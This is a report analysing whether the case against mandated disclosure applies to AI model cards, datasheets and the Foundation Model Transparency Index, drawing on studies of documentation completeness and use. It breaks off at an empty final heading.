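# Model cards, datasheets and AI technical documentation: does an expert audience escape the case against mandated disclosure?

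## The case against mandated disclosure and the limits its authors set

Mandated disclosure laws require one party to a transaction to give the other standard information to help them make a better decision. Lenders must state interest rates, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and food companies must list calories on labels. Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan, argue that mandated disclosure rarely works and that lawmakers should mostly give it up. They made the case in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), a draft that became a 2011 article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review and then a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*.

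The evidence against mandated disclosure comes largely from borrowers, patients and shoppers. Most readers of AI companies' technical documentation are specialists: developers who build products on someone else's model, intermediaries such as auditors and researchers who advise others, and regulators. How much of the case against disclosure still applies when the reader is an expert?

This report covers four documentation regimes. A model card is a structured document that reports an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A datasheet answers a set of questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose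 AI models", a closely related category, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content.

### A chain that has to hold at every link

Ben-Shahar and Schneider use "discloser" for the party that must give information and "disclosee" for the party meant to use it. For a mandate to work, a lawmaker has to identify a real problem and order the right information, the discloser has to assemble it and present it usefully, and the disclosee has to find it, understand it, remember it and use it to make a better decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred mandates in the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan, and reviewed other researchers' studies of how mandates perform. They conclude that mandates seldom meet all these conditions.

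The problems with mandated disclosure start with lawmakers. Disclosure looks cheap to them because the government spends almost nothing and the cost seems to fall on whoever is blamed for the problem. It is also uncontroversial. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for later consumer-credit law, by 92 votes to none. Once lawmakers have chosen disclosure, they require too much of it, because somebody can always imagine a reader whom one more fact would help. Asking readers what they want doesn't solve this. In one large study, 76% of patients wanted to hear of any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare, yet when a Minnesota institute sent out a 16-page report card comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, consumers found it cumbersome. Lawmakers also add requirements after each new scandal and face no equal pressure to remove any.

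Disclosers then have to work out what the law requires. A doctor must tell patients what a reasonable person would think significant. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate the difficulty with aspirin, whose listed side effects run from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reaction. Detailed rules are no easier to follow. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Truth in Lending Act grew so intricate that, according to one legal scholar they quote, the Fed's own compliance pamphlets violated them.

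Even organisations that want to comply can find it hard to assemble the data. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics every year, and one expert who audits the reports had never found a campus fully in compliance. The law also penalises candour, because a college that polices more and encourages students to report crimes will look more dangerous than a lax one. An organisation that doesn't want to disclose can follow the letter of a mandate and still defeat its purpose. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make care worse.

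Even if all of that goes well, the disclosee may not want to decide at all. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information and 33 for wanting to make their own decisions. Many disclosees also cannot understand what they read. In one group, most of whom had some college education, two in five people got a simple probability question wrong or could not turn a percentage into a proportion. Simpler wording helps less than reformers hope, because it takes many more words to express the complex ideas that technical terms condense.

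Adding words leads to overload, in which one disclosure contains more than its reader can absorb. The authors distinguish this familiar complaint from accumulation, which they believe they were the first to notice. Accumulation occurs when many disclosures compete for the same reader's attention, even if each might be tolerable alone. They illustrate it with a fictional Chris Consumer, who tries to read everything the law expects him to read in one day. He reads the warnings on his vitamins and his toaster cord, 3,350 words of terms on a newspaper's website and a 2,023-word privacy notice from the pharmacy, then falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house. They call accumulation their trump card. The objection holds even if Chris is well informed and every document is well drafted, because he has only one day to read them.

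Their last charge is that mandated disclosure can displace other protections. A lawmaker who has passed a mandate can regard the problem as solved and skip the harder work of regulating the conduct itself. Disclosure can also weaken existing protections. American courts may strike out an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller can answer that charge by producing the correct form, signed.

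### Fifty forms at a mortgage closing

A mortgage closing, the meeting at which a borrower signs for a home loan, shows why Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload from accumulation. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to simplify mortgage disclosures. It tested new templates on people and produced forms that did well in its experiments. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the result admirable in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review.

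At a real closing, though, the borrower receives at least 50 forms, only one of which is the Bureau's. Other statutes require the rest, which cover insurance, taxation, privacy, security, constitutional rights and fraud, according to Ben-Shahar's (2014) summary of the book. Together the forms easily exceed a hundred pages. Even if every form were as good as the Bureau's, nobody could read them all, and no agency has the authority to reduce their number. The book compares attention to a common pasture, which each lawmaker uses without counting the loss to the others. Good drafting can relieve overload within a single form, but it doesn't reduce the number of forms.

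The example is strong partly because a house buyer sees these papers a few times in a lifetime and deals with people who handle them every week.

### What the authors leave out of range

The authors accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it, and their explanation bears on every reader of AI documentation. They write that experts build up a store of patterns from past cases. Experts can then recognise a new case as typical and know which cues matter, so they can ignore most of the information that would overwhelm a novice. People learn this skill through practice and cannot get it from a document.

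Yet the same draft contains evidence that expertise only partly protects against overload. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked expert handicappers to predict horse races and gave them 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts about each. With more facts, they became more confident and less consistent, but no more accurate. Employers' specialists who chose health plans for whole workforces did little better than ordinary buyers. Only about a fifth used any system for weighing features against each other, and 12% went by a single factor such as cost. So experts can also be overloaded, though it takes more information, perhaps much more.

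The second exemption is for very simple information. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, which anyone can use. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by as much as 20% after the grades were introduced. Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) described the evidence on restaurant grades as mixed, since other scholars had doubted the Los Angeles figure and Daniel Ho had found essentially no benefit in New York, San Diego and several other cities. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score at later inspections. The 2014 book itself reports these failures alongside the Los Angeles result. Even a grade that is easy to read is useful only if the inspection behind it is reliable.

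The third limit is that the critique does not cover reports to government. It emerged in reply to Eric Orts of the Wharton School, who asked in *Defending Disclosure*, another of The Regulatory Review's 2015 essays, whether the critics of mandated disclosure would also abandon driver's licences, passports and tax returns. He offered the reports that systemically important financial institutions must make to the Federal Reserve as a mandate that might well succeed. *Response to Disclosurites*, which uses "disclosurites" for the technique's supporters, answered that reports to government were never the target. A government collects income figures or emissions data in order to command and control, whereas mandated disclosure is supposed to inform the people making a deal so that nobody has to command them. The critique therefore covers the form that a lender gives a borrower but not the report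 that a bank gives its supervisor.

The definition and these limits suggest three questions to ask of any document: does a law require it, is its reader a party to the transaction, and is that reader inexpert? For the mortgage form, the answer to all three is yes, so the critique applies in full. Where an answer is no, the objections that depend on it need a new argument, but the document may still not work.

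Model cards, datasheets and the Transparency Index are not mandated. Researchers devised them, and developers take part by choice. The complaints that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and never prune it therefore do not apply. The problems of overload and accumulation remain, because a long document tires its reader whether or not a law requires it.

Voluntary disclosure also has a weakness, which the authors' work does not address. Writing in The Regulatory Review's series, Ginger Jin describes Maricopa County, Arizona, which from 2011 let each restaurant decide whether to post its grade. Only 57.6% of inspections led to an online posting, and 48% of the restaurants that did not post had earned an A, so customers could infer little from a missing grade. Violations per inspection fell only slightly. Salad dressing is a clearer example. Before a 1990 American law required nutrition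 labels, makers of low-fat dressings typically printed the fat content and makers of high-fat dressings did not. Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the labels became compulsory.

### Replies from Craswell and Bubb

Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor, puts his agreement with the critique at roughly 85%. His main objection is that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never say what would count as success. Many of the studies they cite report partial results, including one in which only 22% of patients could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count that as failure, but it might equally mean that the label helped 22% of its readers, and nobody had weighed that gain against the cost. On Craswell's reading, none of the studies they cite made that comparison and found a net loss. The evidence therefore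 shows that individual steps in the disclosure process work poorly, but not that the costs of the whole process exceed its benefits.

He also separates a disclosure's static aim, which is to help buyers choose among the products now on sale, from its dynamic aim, which is to give sellers a reason to improve them. He writes *s* for a product's true safety and *r* for a buyer's estimate of it. Static success means bringing *r* closer to *s*. Dynamic success depends on ∂r/∂s, the amount by which the estimate moves when true safety moves, which is ideally 1. If it is below 1, a seller who makes a safer product gets too little credit for it and so has too little reason to improve it.

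A disclosure can achieve one of the two aims without the other, and the aims can even conflict. Suppose every food packet carried the same warning that high sodium is dangerous. Buyers might form a more accurate view of sodium in general but pay less attention to differences between brands. Conversely, few drivers could explain how the government measures fuel economy, yet a carmaker can still gain sales from a better number. A disclosure may therefore change the discloser's behavior even if readers do not understand it.

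Craswell's best evidence comes from cigarettes. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, American smokers could find tar and nicotine figures in magazines or advertisements in some years but not in others. Average tar and nicotine levels typically fell in the years with disclosure and stopped falling in the years without it. A steady shift in public attitudes to smoking would not produce that pattern.

Jin adds cases in which readers hardly reacted. After Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, the badly rated ones later recorded lower patient mortality, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. Large water utilities that had to report contaminants cut their severe health violations by 40 to 57%, even though their customers could hardly switch to another supplier. Fear of looking bad seems to have been enough to prompt these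 improvements. This is probably the most serious gap in the critique, because its longest section, on disclosees, assumes that disclosure has to work through the reader's decision.

Ryan Bubb of New York University objects more to the 2014 book's remedy, a presumption against disclosure mandates, than to its diagnosis. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) calls this presumption an "ism" like the one the book attacks. He would test disclosures one by one, with no presumption either way, and expects that this would eliminate many of them. The book takes the restaurant grades as a sign that accuracy and consistency are hard to achieve, but Bubb wants to know what Los Angeles did differently and whether other cities could copy it.

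The mortgage closing is a difficult case for Bubb's proposal. The Bureau tested its form, and the form passed. But testing one document at a time cannot measure how much it reduces the attention left for the others, which is why Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that cost-benefit analysis of single disclosures is futile. Bubb does stress that laboratory results predict real behaviour poorly and that agencies seldom test in the field. A field trial at actual closings would at least show whether anyone read the new form, but it would not give any agency the power to remove the other documents.

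Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2015 reply addresses Jin by name, but not Craswell or Bubb. In it, they say they never claimed that all disclosure must fail. They argue that the successes are few and modest, and the failures so large that the method itself must be defective. They would repeal every useless mandate, partly to reduce the accumulation of disclosures. This argument rests on the overall record and does not rebut Craswell's mechanism. Their 2010 draft had partly conceded that mechanism, observing that posted grades lead some restaurants to clean up, so diners need not study the data.

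When Jin wrote that she reads food labels, they replied that they sometimes do too, but doubted that the benefit reaches less literate shoppers, who need the help more. That is a fair objection to a consumer label, but it is much weaker against a document written for engineers.

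## Model cards and datasheets: who they are written for and whether they are used

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card, a one- to two-page record of what a trained model is for and how well it works, and proposed that anyone who releases a model should attach one. They were responding to several cases in which people learned of a model's faults only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems make far more errors on darker-skinned women.

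### What the two documents contain

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card with nine sections and demonstrated it on a model that detects smiles in photographs. *Model Details* identifies the developers, the version and the type of model. *Intended Use* covers applications such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how a face looked. *Factors* lists whatever might change performance, here age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting. *Metrics* explains the choice of error rates. *Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* describe the photos, which all came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. *Quantitative Analyses* gives the test results. *Ethical Considerations* notes that the faces belong to public figures, and *Caveats and Recommendations* states that the tests did not cover race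 or skin type.

The test results are the most important part of the card. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers break them down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older men. The smile card reports four error rates for each. The false positive rate is the share of non-smiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so a "smiling" label was more likely to be wrong when the face was an older man's. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, and a single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems.

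A datasheet documents the data a model learns from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists more than 50 questions, arranged by the stages of a dataset's life. The first questions cover motivation (who made the dataset, for what task and with whose money) and composition (what each entry is, what is missing and whether the data identify anyone). The next cover collection, including how the creators obtained the data, what they paid their workers and whether the people in the dataset consented. The rest cover cleaning and labelling, tasks the dataset should not be used for, distribution, and maintenance, including how users will hear about corrections.

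### Engineers first, the public second

Mitchell and colleagues name seven groups of readers for model cards. Four work with models directly, including "software developers working on products that use the model's predictions". The other three are organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and "impacted individuals who may experience effects from a model". Gebru and colleagues rank their readers more openly. They write that datasheets are for "dataset creators and dataset consumers", the latter being people who train or test models on the data. They add that datasheets might also help policymakers, consumer advocates, affected communities and the people whose data a dataset contains.

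So both documents are written mainly for practitioners, with the public as a hoped-for extra. Boyd (2020), however, in the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, classes both as lay-language documents and thinks that managers, citizens and auditors can read a datasheet. That is fair for most of the datasheet's questions, but much less convincing for a model card that reports false omission rates with bootstrapped confidence intervals. A person whom a model misjudges usually had no part in choosing it, so a card cannot help them decide in the way that a loan form is meant to help a borrower. At best, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, it might help them seek a remedy.

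*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the model card to the nutrition label on food and the datasheet for electronic components, which are meant for different readers. A nutrition label is for a shopper with a few seconds to spare, and the evidence on shoppers is discouraging. Even the Dataset Nutrition Label is not designed for just one kind of reader. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes some of its modules as non-technical and others as highly technical, with machine-generated statistics.

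An electronics datasheet is for an engineer who needs a particular value, such as a capacitor's deviation from ideal behaviour, and knows how to use it. This is the better analogy for AI documentation, but Gebru and colleagues point out that electronic components also have international testing standards, written by a body in which close to 20,000 experts take part. Machine learning had no standard stress tests when Mitchell and colleagues wrote. They conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. Gebru and colleagues likewise said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. An expert can interpret a number better than a shopper can, but cannot tell from the card alone whether the number is right.

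### Which sections get filled in

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing AI models, which displays each model's description under the label "model card". In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found cards for 32,111 of its 74,970 models, about 43%, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Using keywords to detect sections, they found that 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the shares were higher but still under half, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

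A second study from the same period tested whether documents labelled as model cards contained more information than those without the label. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) recorded whether each of 22 items appeared in 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards. Eighteen of the items appeared in fewer than half the documents. Only 32% of the documents described uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems or measured them. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of this information as the descriptions that did not mention model cards. Companies and GitHub developers that had chosen to adopt the format produced more complete documents.

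These scores are generous, because a vague sentence counted as a yes. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used type of language model), which earned credit for describing suitable inputs although it didn't indicate whether the model could handle news, reviews or social media. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, was far more useful. It included a warning engineers could act on, that the model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and anything in poor light.

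More models have cards now. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them. The average card had grown from 191 words in 2022 to 436, though half had 238 words or fewer. It is harder to tell whether the neglected sections have improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90%, but its sample was small and its method different, so the increase from the earlier figure of 15.4% is weak evidence of progress. More than 80% of the 100 cards had nothing on interpretability, or how to explain the model's outputs.

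The largest recent measurement, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), is less encouraging. It tried to generate a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and origins, from each of 97,940 model pages. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and model-card documentation was among the weakest categories. Data documentation has similar gaps. *TEDI* (2025) applied 143 indicators to the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine several kinds of media. Many popular datasets fell short of its minimum ethical standards, and their documentation made them hard to compare.

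The gaps in model cards follow a pattern. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sample code in 17 of 18 popular Hugging Face cards and links to a code repository in 16, both of which help a developer run the model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn mostly from published guidelines. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or results, none covered explainability, and only one reported an audit. The comparison is harsh, since the original model card proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, and ten cards are too few to represent a platform. But Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej suspect that developers may treat cards as marketing tools, and this fits the larger studies too. Makers of fatty salad dressings also left out the fat content for marketing reasons.

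A missing limitations section may also have a more innocent explanation. Hugging Face's user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Documentation also competes with developers' other work, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of research on data documentation. Both explanations are probably true, and a reader can't tell which applies in a given case.

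### What practitioners do with them

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards change behaviour. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them. The new cards averaged 597 words and took an average of 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They wanted to estimate a difference in differences, which is the change in downloads for models with new cards minus the change for the others over the same weeks.

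In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the new cards had no visible effect. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have muted the result for the larger batch, but I doubt it explains much.

 The holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models as well.

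Even a clear rise in downloads would be an odd measure of a model card's success, because a card that works as intended should sometimes persuade a developer not to use the model. Downloads show that a fuller page attracts people, but not that anyone read the limitations or chose better because of them.

Boyd's experiment comes closer to the decision. In July 2020 she gave 23 machine learning engineers, some of them students, a task from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour on its security cameras. All received a sample of 171 face photos, about 89% of them of white people and 71% of men. Eleven also received a datasheet, which stated that the source was heavily white and male and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. The engineers then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do.

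Ten of the 11 engineers given the datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 22% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, so the counts alone are weak evidence of an effect. The engineers' comments are more persuasive. One engineer read the whole datasheet in order, joking that much of it had nothing to do with the task, but on reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset altogether had the datasheet.

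The study's setting probably made the datasheet look more effective than it would otherwise have been. The engineers knew that a researcher was watching, the datasheet was unusually frank, and protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. Boyd also found an easier intervention, which was to ask the engineers directly about ethical or legal problems. She did this at the end of each interview, and by the time it was over, every engineer had named at least one problem except one, who had a datasheet but never opened it.

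Evidence from ordinary work is thinner and less favourable. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who counted documentation among their biggest challenges and found that the documentation of public datasets was never enough to understand the data. These experts could have used the information but complained that it was missing, which is almost the reverse of the borrower's problem at a mortgage closing.

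### When the document gets long

Even expert readers notice when a document is long. Three of the engineers in Boyd's study opened the datasheet, exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but all three came back when they had a question about the data. Engineers use electronics datasheets in the same way, which suggests that a long document can serve an expert who knows what to look for. It helps less with a problem the expert has not thought to look for, such as missing consent.

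Most Hugging Face cards are too short to cause overload. Even the 18 popular ones in *Learning From the Best* averaged 1,129 words, roughly the two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The problem is closer to accumulation, because developers constantly adapt each other's models. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM model across five generations, and found that an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. A developer who wants a model's full history may have to read several cards. In Bhat's sample, 45 of the 132 documents also referred readers to an academic paper without summarising its key points.

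The system cards that leading AI companies publish with new models are much longer than the original proposal for model cards allowed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to 120 pages, 60 times the proposed upper limit. Some of that growth is reasonable, since a general-purpose model has far more uses and dangers than a smile detector. But a developer choosing between three such models would face hundreds of pages, and expertise may not protect them from overload, since the expert horse-racing handicappers grew more confident without growing more accurate. Length alone doesn't prove overload, because a developer can search for the one test that matters. But a document this long no longer lets someone grasp quickly what a model should and should not be used for, as Mitchell and colleagues intended.

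### What the writer gets out of it

A document that nobody reads may still do some good if writing it makes the developer think. Gebru and colleagues put this reflection first among their aims for dataset creators. They ask creators to read every question before collecting any data, while there is still time to change course, and they word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. When product teams at two large American technology companies tried out a draft, they tended to avoid its separate section on legal and ethical matters, so Gebru and colleagues moved those questions to the relevant stages of the work.

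This benefit comes from having to answer the question, even if nobody reads the answer. It is separate from Craswell's point that disclosure can improve a seller's conduct, which depends on buyers responding, or at least on the seller expecting them to. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Perspective API's toxicity detector, which scores how offensive a comment is. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users discovered, and a later version treated these terms more evenly. The developers fixed the model without a card, though one published at launch, with results for each term, could plausibly have exposed the fault sooner.

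Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays a model card's sections beside a data scientist's code and prompts for any that are missing, and tested it with 16 participants. Those who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the context in which they were developing the model. This was a lab task, and the study does not show whether the added attention would lead to better models.

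Automation threatens the reflection that documentation is meant to prompt in developers, even where it helps readers. Gebru and colleagues said that nobody should automate datasheets, because doing so would defeat this purpose. Yet in Liang's 2022 data, model-building software had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, and Laufer and colleagues found wording that indicates automatic generation in about 30% of adapted models' cards. Researchers now want language models to write much more of the text. *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for machine-written model and data cards, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) pursues the same goal. Automation improves emissions figures, since software can record energy use more reliably than a person can. A generated answer about which uses to avoid might fill a gap for the reader, but the developer will not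 have had to think about the question.

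## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: experts reading on behalf of others

Few developers have time to read a 120-page system card for every model they consider. A specialist could read such documents for them and pass on a judgement. The most systematic attempt at this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in October 2023 with researchers from Princeton and MIT. A company earns a point for publishing the results of a risk test even if they are alarming, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

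Bommasani et al. (2023) launched the index in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, hoping to encourage industry standards and regulation. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), lists policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors as people who could use it to press for change. Of these, only the clients and consumers are choosing a model for themselves.

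### From disclosure to point

The Index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them cover upstream resources, meaning the data, labour, computing power and energy that go into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover downstream use, such as usage policies, monitoring and who the customers are.

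Indicator 21 asks how much computing a company used in its model's final training run. To earn the point, the company must give a figure in suitable units, usually floating point operations (FLOPs, or single arithmetic steps), and explain how it measured them. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM multiplies the work one chip did in an hour by the hours its chips ran:

6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per chip-hour × 832,102 chip-hours ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs

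IBM got the point, although the figure describes Granite 3.0 8B and the model under assessment was Granite 3.3.

An expert can check this number. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of training text). IBM reports 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, which gives 5.76 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of its own estimate. The same arithmetic also helps competitors, because anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third. Google gave much the same reason for withholding its figure.

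A company can sometimes earn a point without supplying the information. IBM earned one for describing what it pays data suppliers, although it said its contract with one supplier, Webhose, prohibited disclosure. It earned five more upstream points by stating that it did not train on customers' data or acquire new data made by people. Those are real answers, but they are easier to give than an account of what a company pays thousands of data workers.

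The index gives no points for partial answers. OpenAI said that it trained o3 on public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers, yet Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it zero for data acquisition methods. IBM described the people who created its data, but the scorers gave it no point for this in 2024, even though they conceded in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* report that the disclosure "provides useful information".

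Two researchers score each indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then had a week to respond initially. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

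### Three editions

| Edition | Companies or developers | Average | Highest | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to write their own reports for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

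The fall in scores in 2025 does not compare like with like. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier versions and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities simply as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The four companies new to the Index averaged only 21.5. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, the lowest scores that year.

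Individual companies' disclosures give better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had reported the type and number of chips it used, but gave only the type for its newer model. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. So some companies did become more secretive, but the averages can't show by how much.

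No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are several generations old.

### Do expert customers get more?

In 2025, companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest. The four in this group, IBM (95), Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66) and Amazon (39), averaged 68. The seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap was widest for upstream disclosures, where the first group earned around five times as many points as the others.

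Wan and colleagues suggest that expert customers may explain this. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data and safety tests. An ordinary chatbot user can do little with that information. If this explanation is right, experts can obtain useful disclosure through the market, without a mandate.

The sample is too small to settle the question. All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Self-reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, since the other three companies that wrote their own reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged about 36. But Amazon did little better than those three, so the pattern depends on the other three business suppliers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

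Some companies also declined to take part, and one told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. The expert-customer explanation predicts the opposite. Leaving such companies out may raise the group's average.

The high scorers may also have had less to protect. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Companies that have invested far more in computing may see the details as a competitive advantage. Expert customers probably do encourage disclosure, but we cannot use these scores to separate their influence from the effect of having less to protect.

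### What a single score leaves out

A score out of 100 is much easier to use than a hundred answers, but it leaves out most of what an expert would want to know. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39 in 2025, although Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for testing its model's risks before release. Restaurant hygiene grades have a similar weakness, since diners cannot see which violations led to a B. The Index does publish the answers behind each score, so a specialist can look up the ones that matter, but someone who sees only the ranking cannot.

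Some of the sharpest criticism came from developers who release their models openly. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), published by the open-source research group EleutherAI, argued that the Index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Its main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for BLOOM-Z, such as how many people the model affected, which nobody can track once a model is free to download. By their own rescoring it deserved 85%, when the highest official score was 54%. They had an interest in the result, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

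Their comparison with GPT-4 is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model, yet received half the points for methods and basic model information. EleutherAI counted only three points out of 100 for releasing the trained model and its data, which let outsiders check a developer's claims. The critics also expected companies to treat the Index as a target and hire staff to write documents that answer its questions but help nobody. They called it a "mostly pay-to-win game" that would favour large companies.

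The Index team answered some of these criticisms in correspondence quoted by the critics. They said that a developer could earn points by disclosing that it did not store or sell user data, and that releasing a model openly counted towards six indicators. The critics replied that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released openly, had earned five of those six points. The 2025 revisions address several of the complaints, although Wan and colleagues do not present them as a reply. OpenAI now scores zero for model information, and companies get credit for explaining why they lack a figure and who holds it. The Index also excludes non-profit and academic developers, because their practices differ from those of companies.

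The prediction about large companies was only half right. Effort does earn points, and almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the examples the researchers supplied. But most of the largest companies have not made that effort. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, well behind the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues think big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

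### Who acts on the scores

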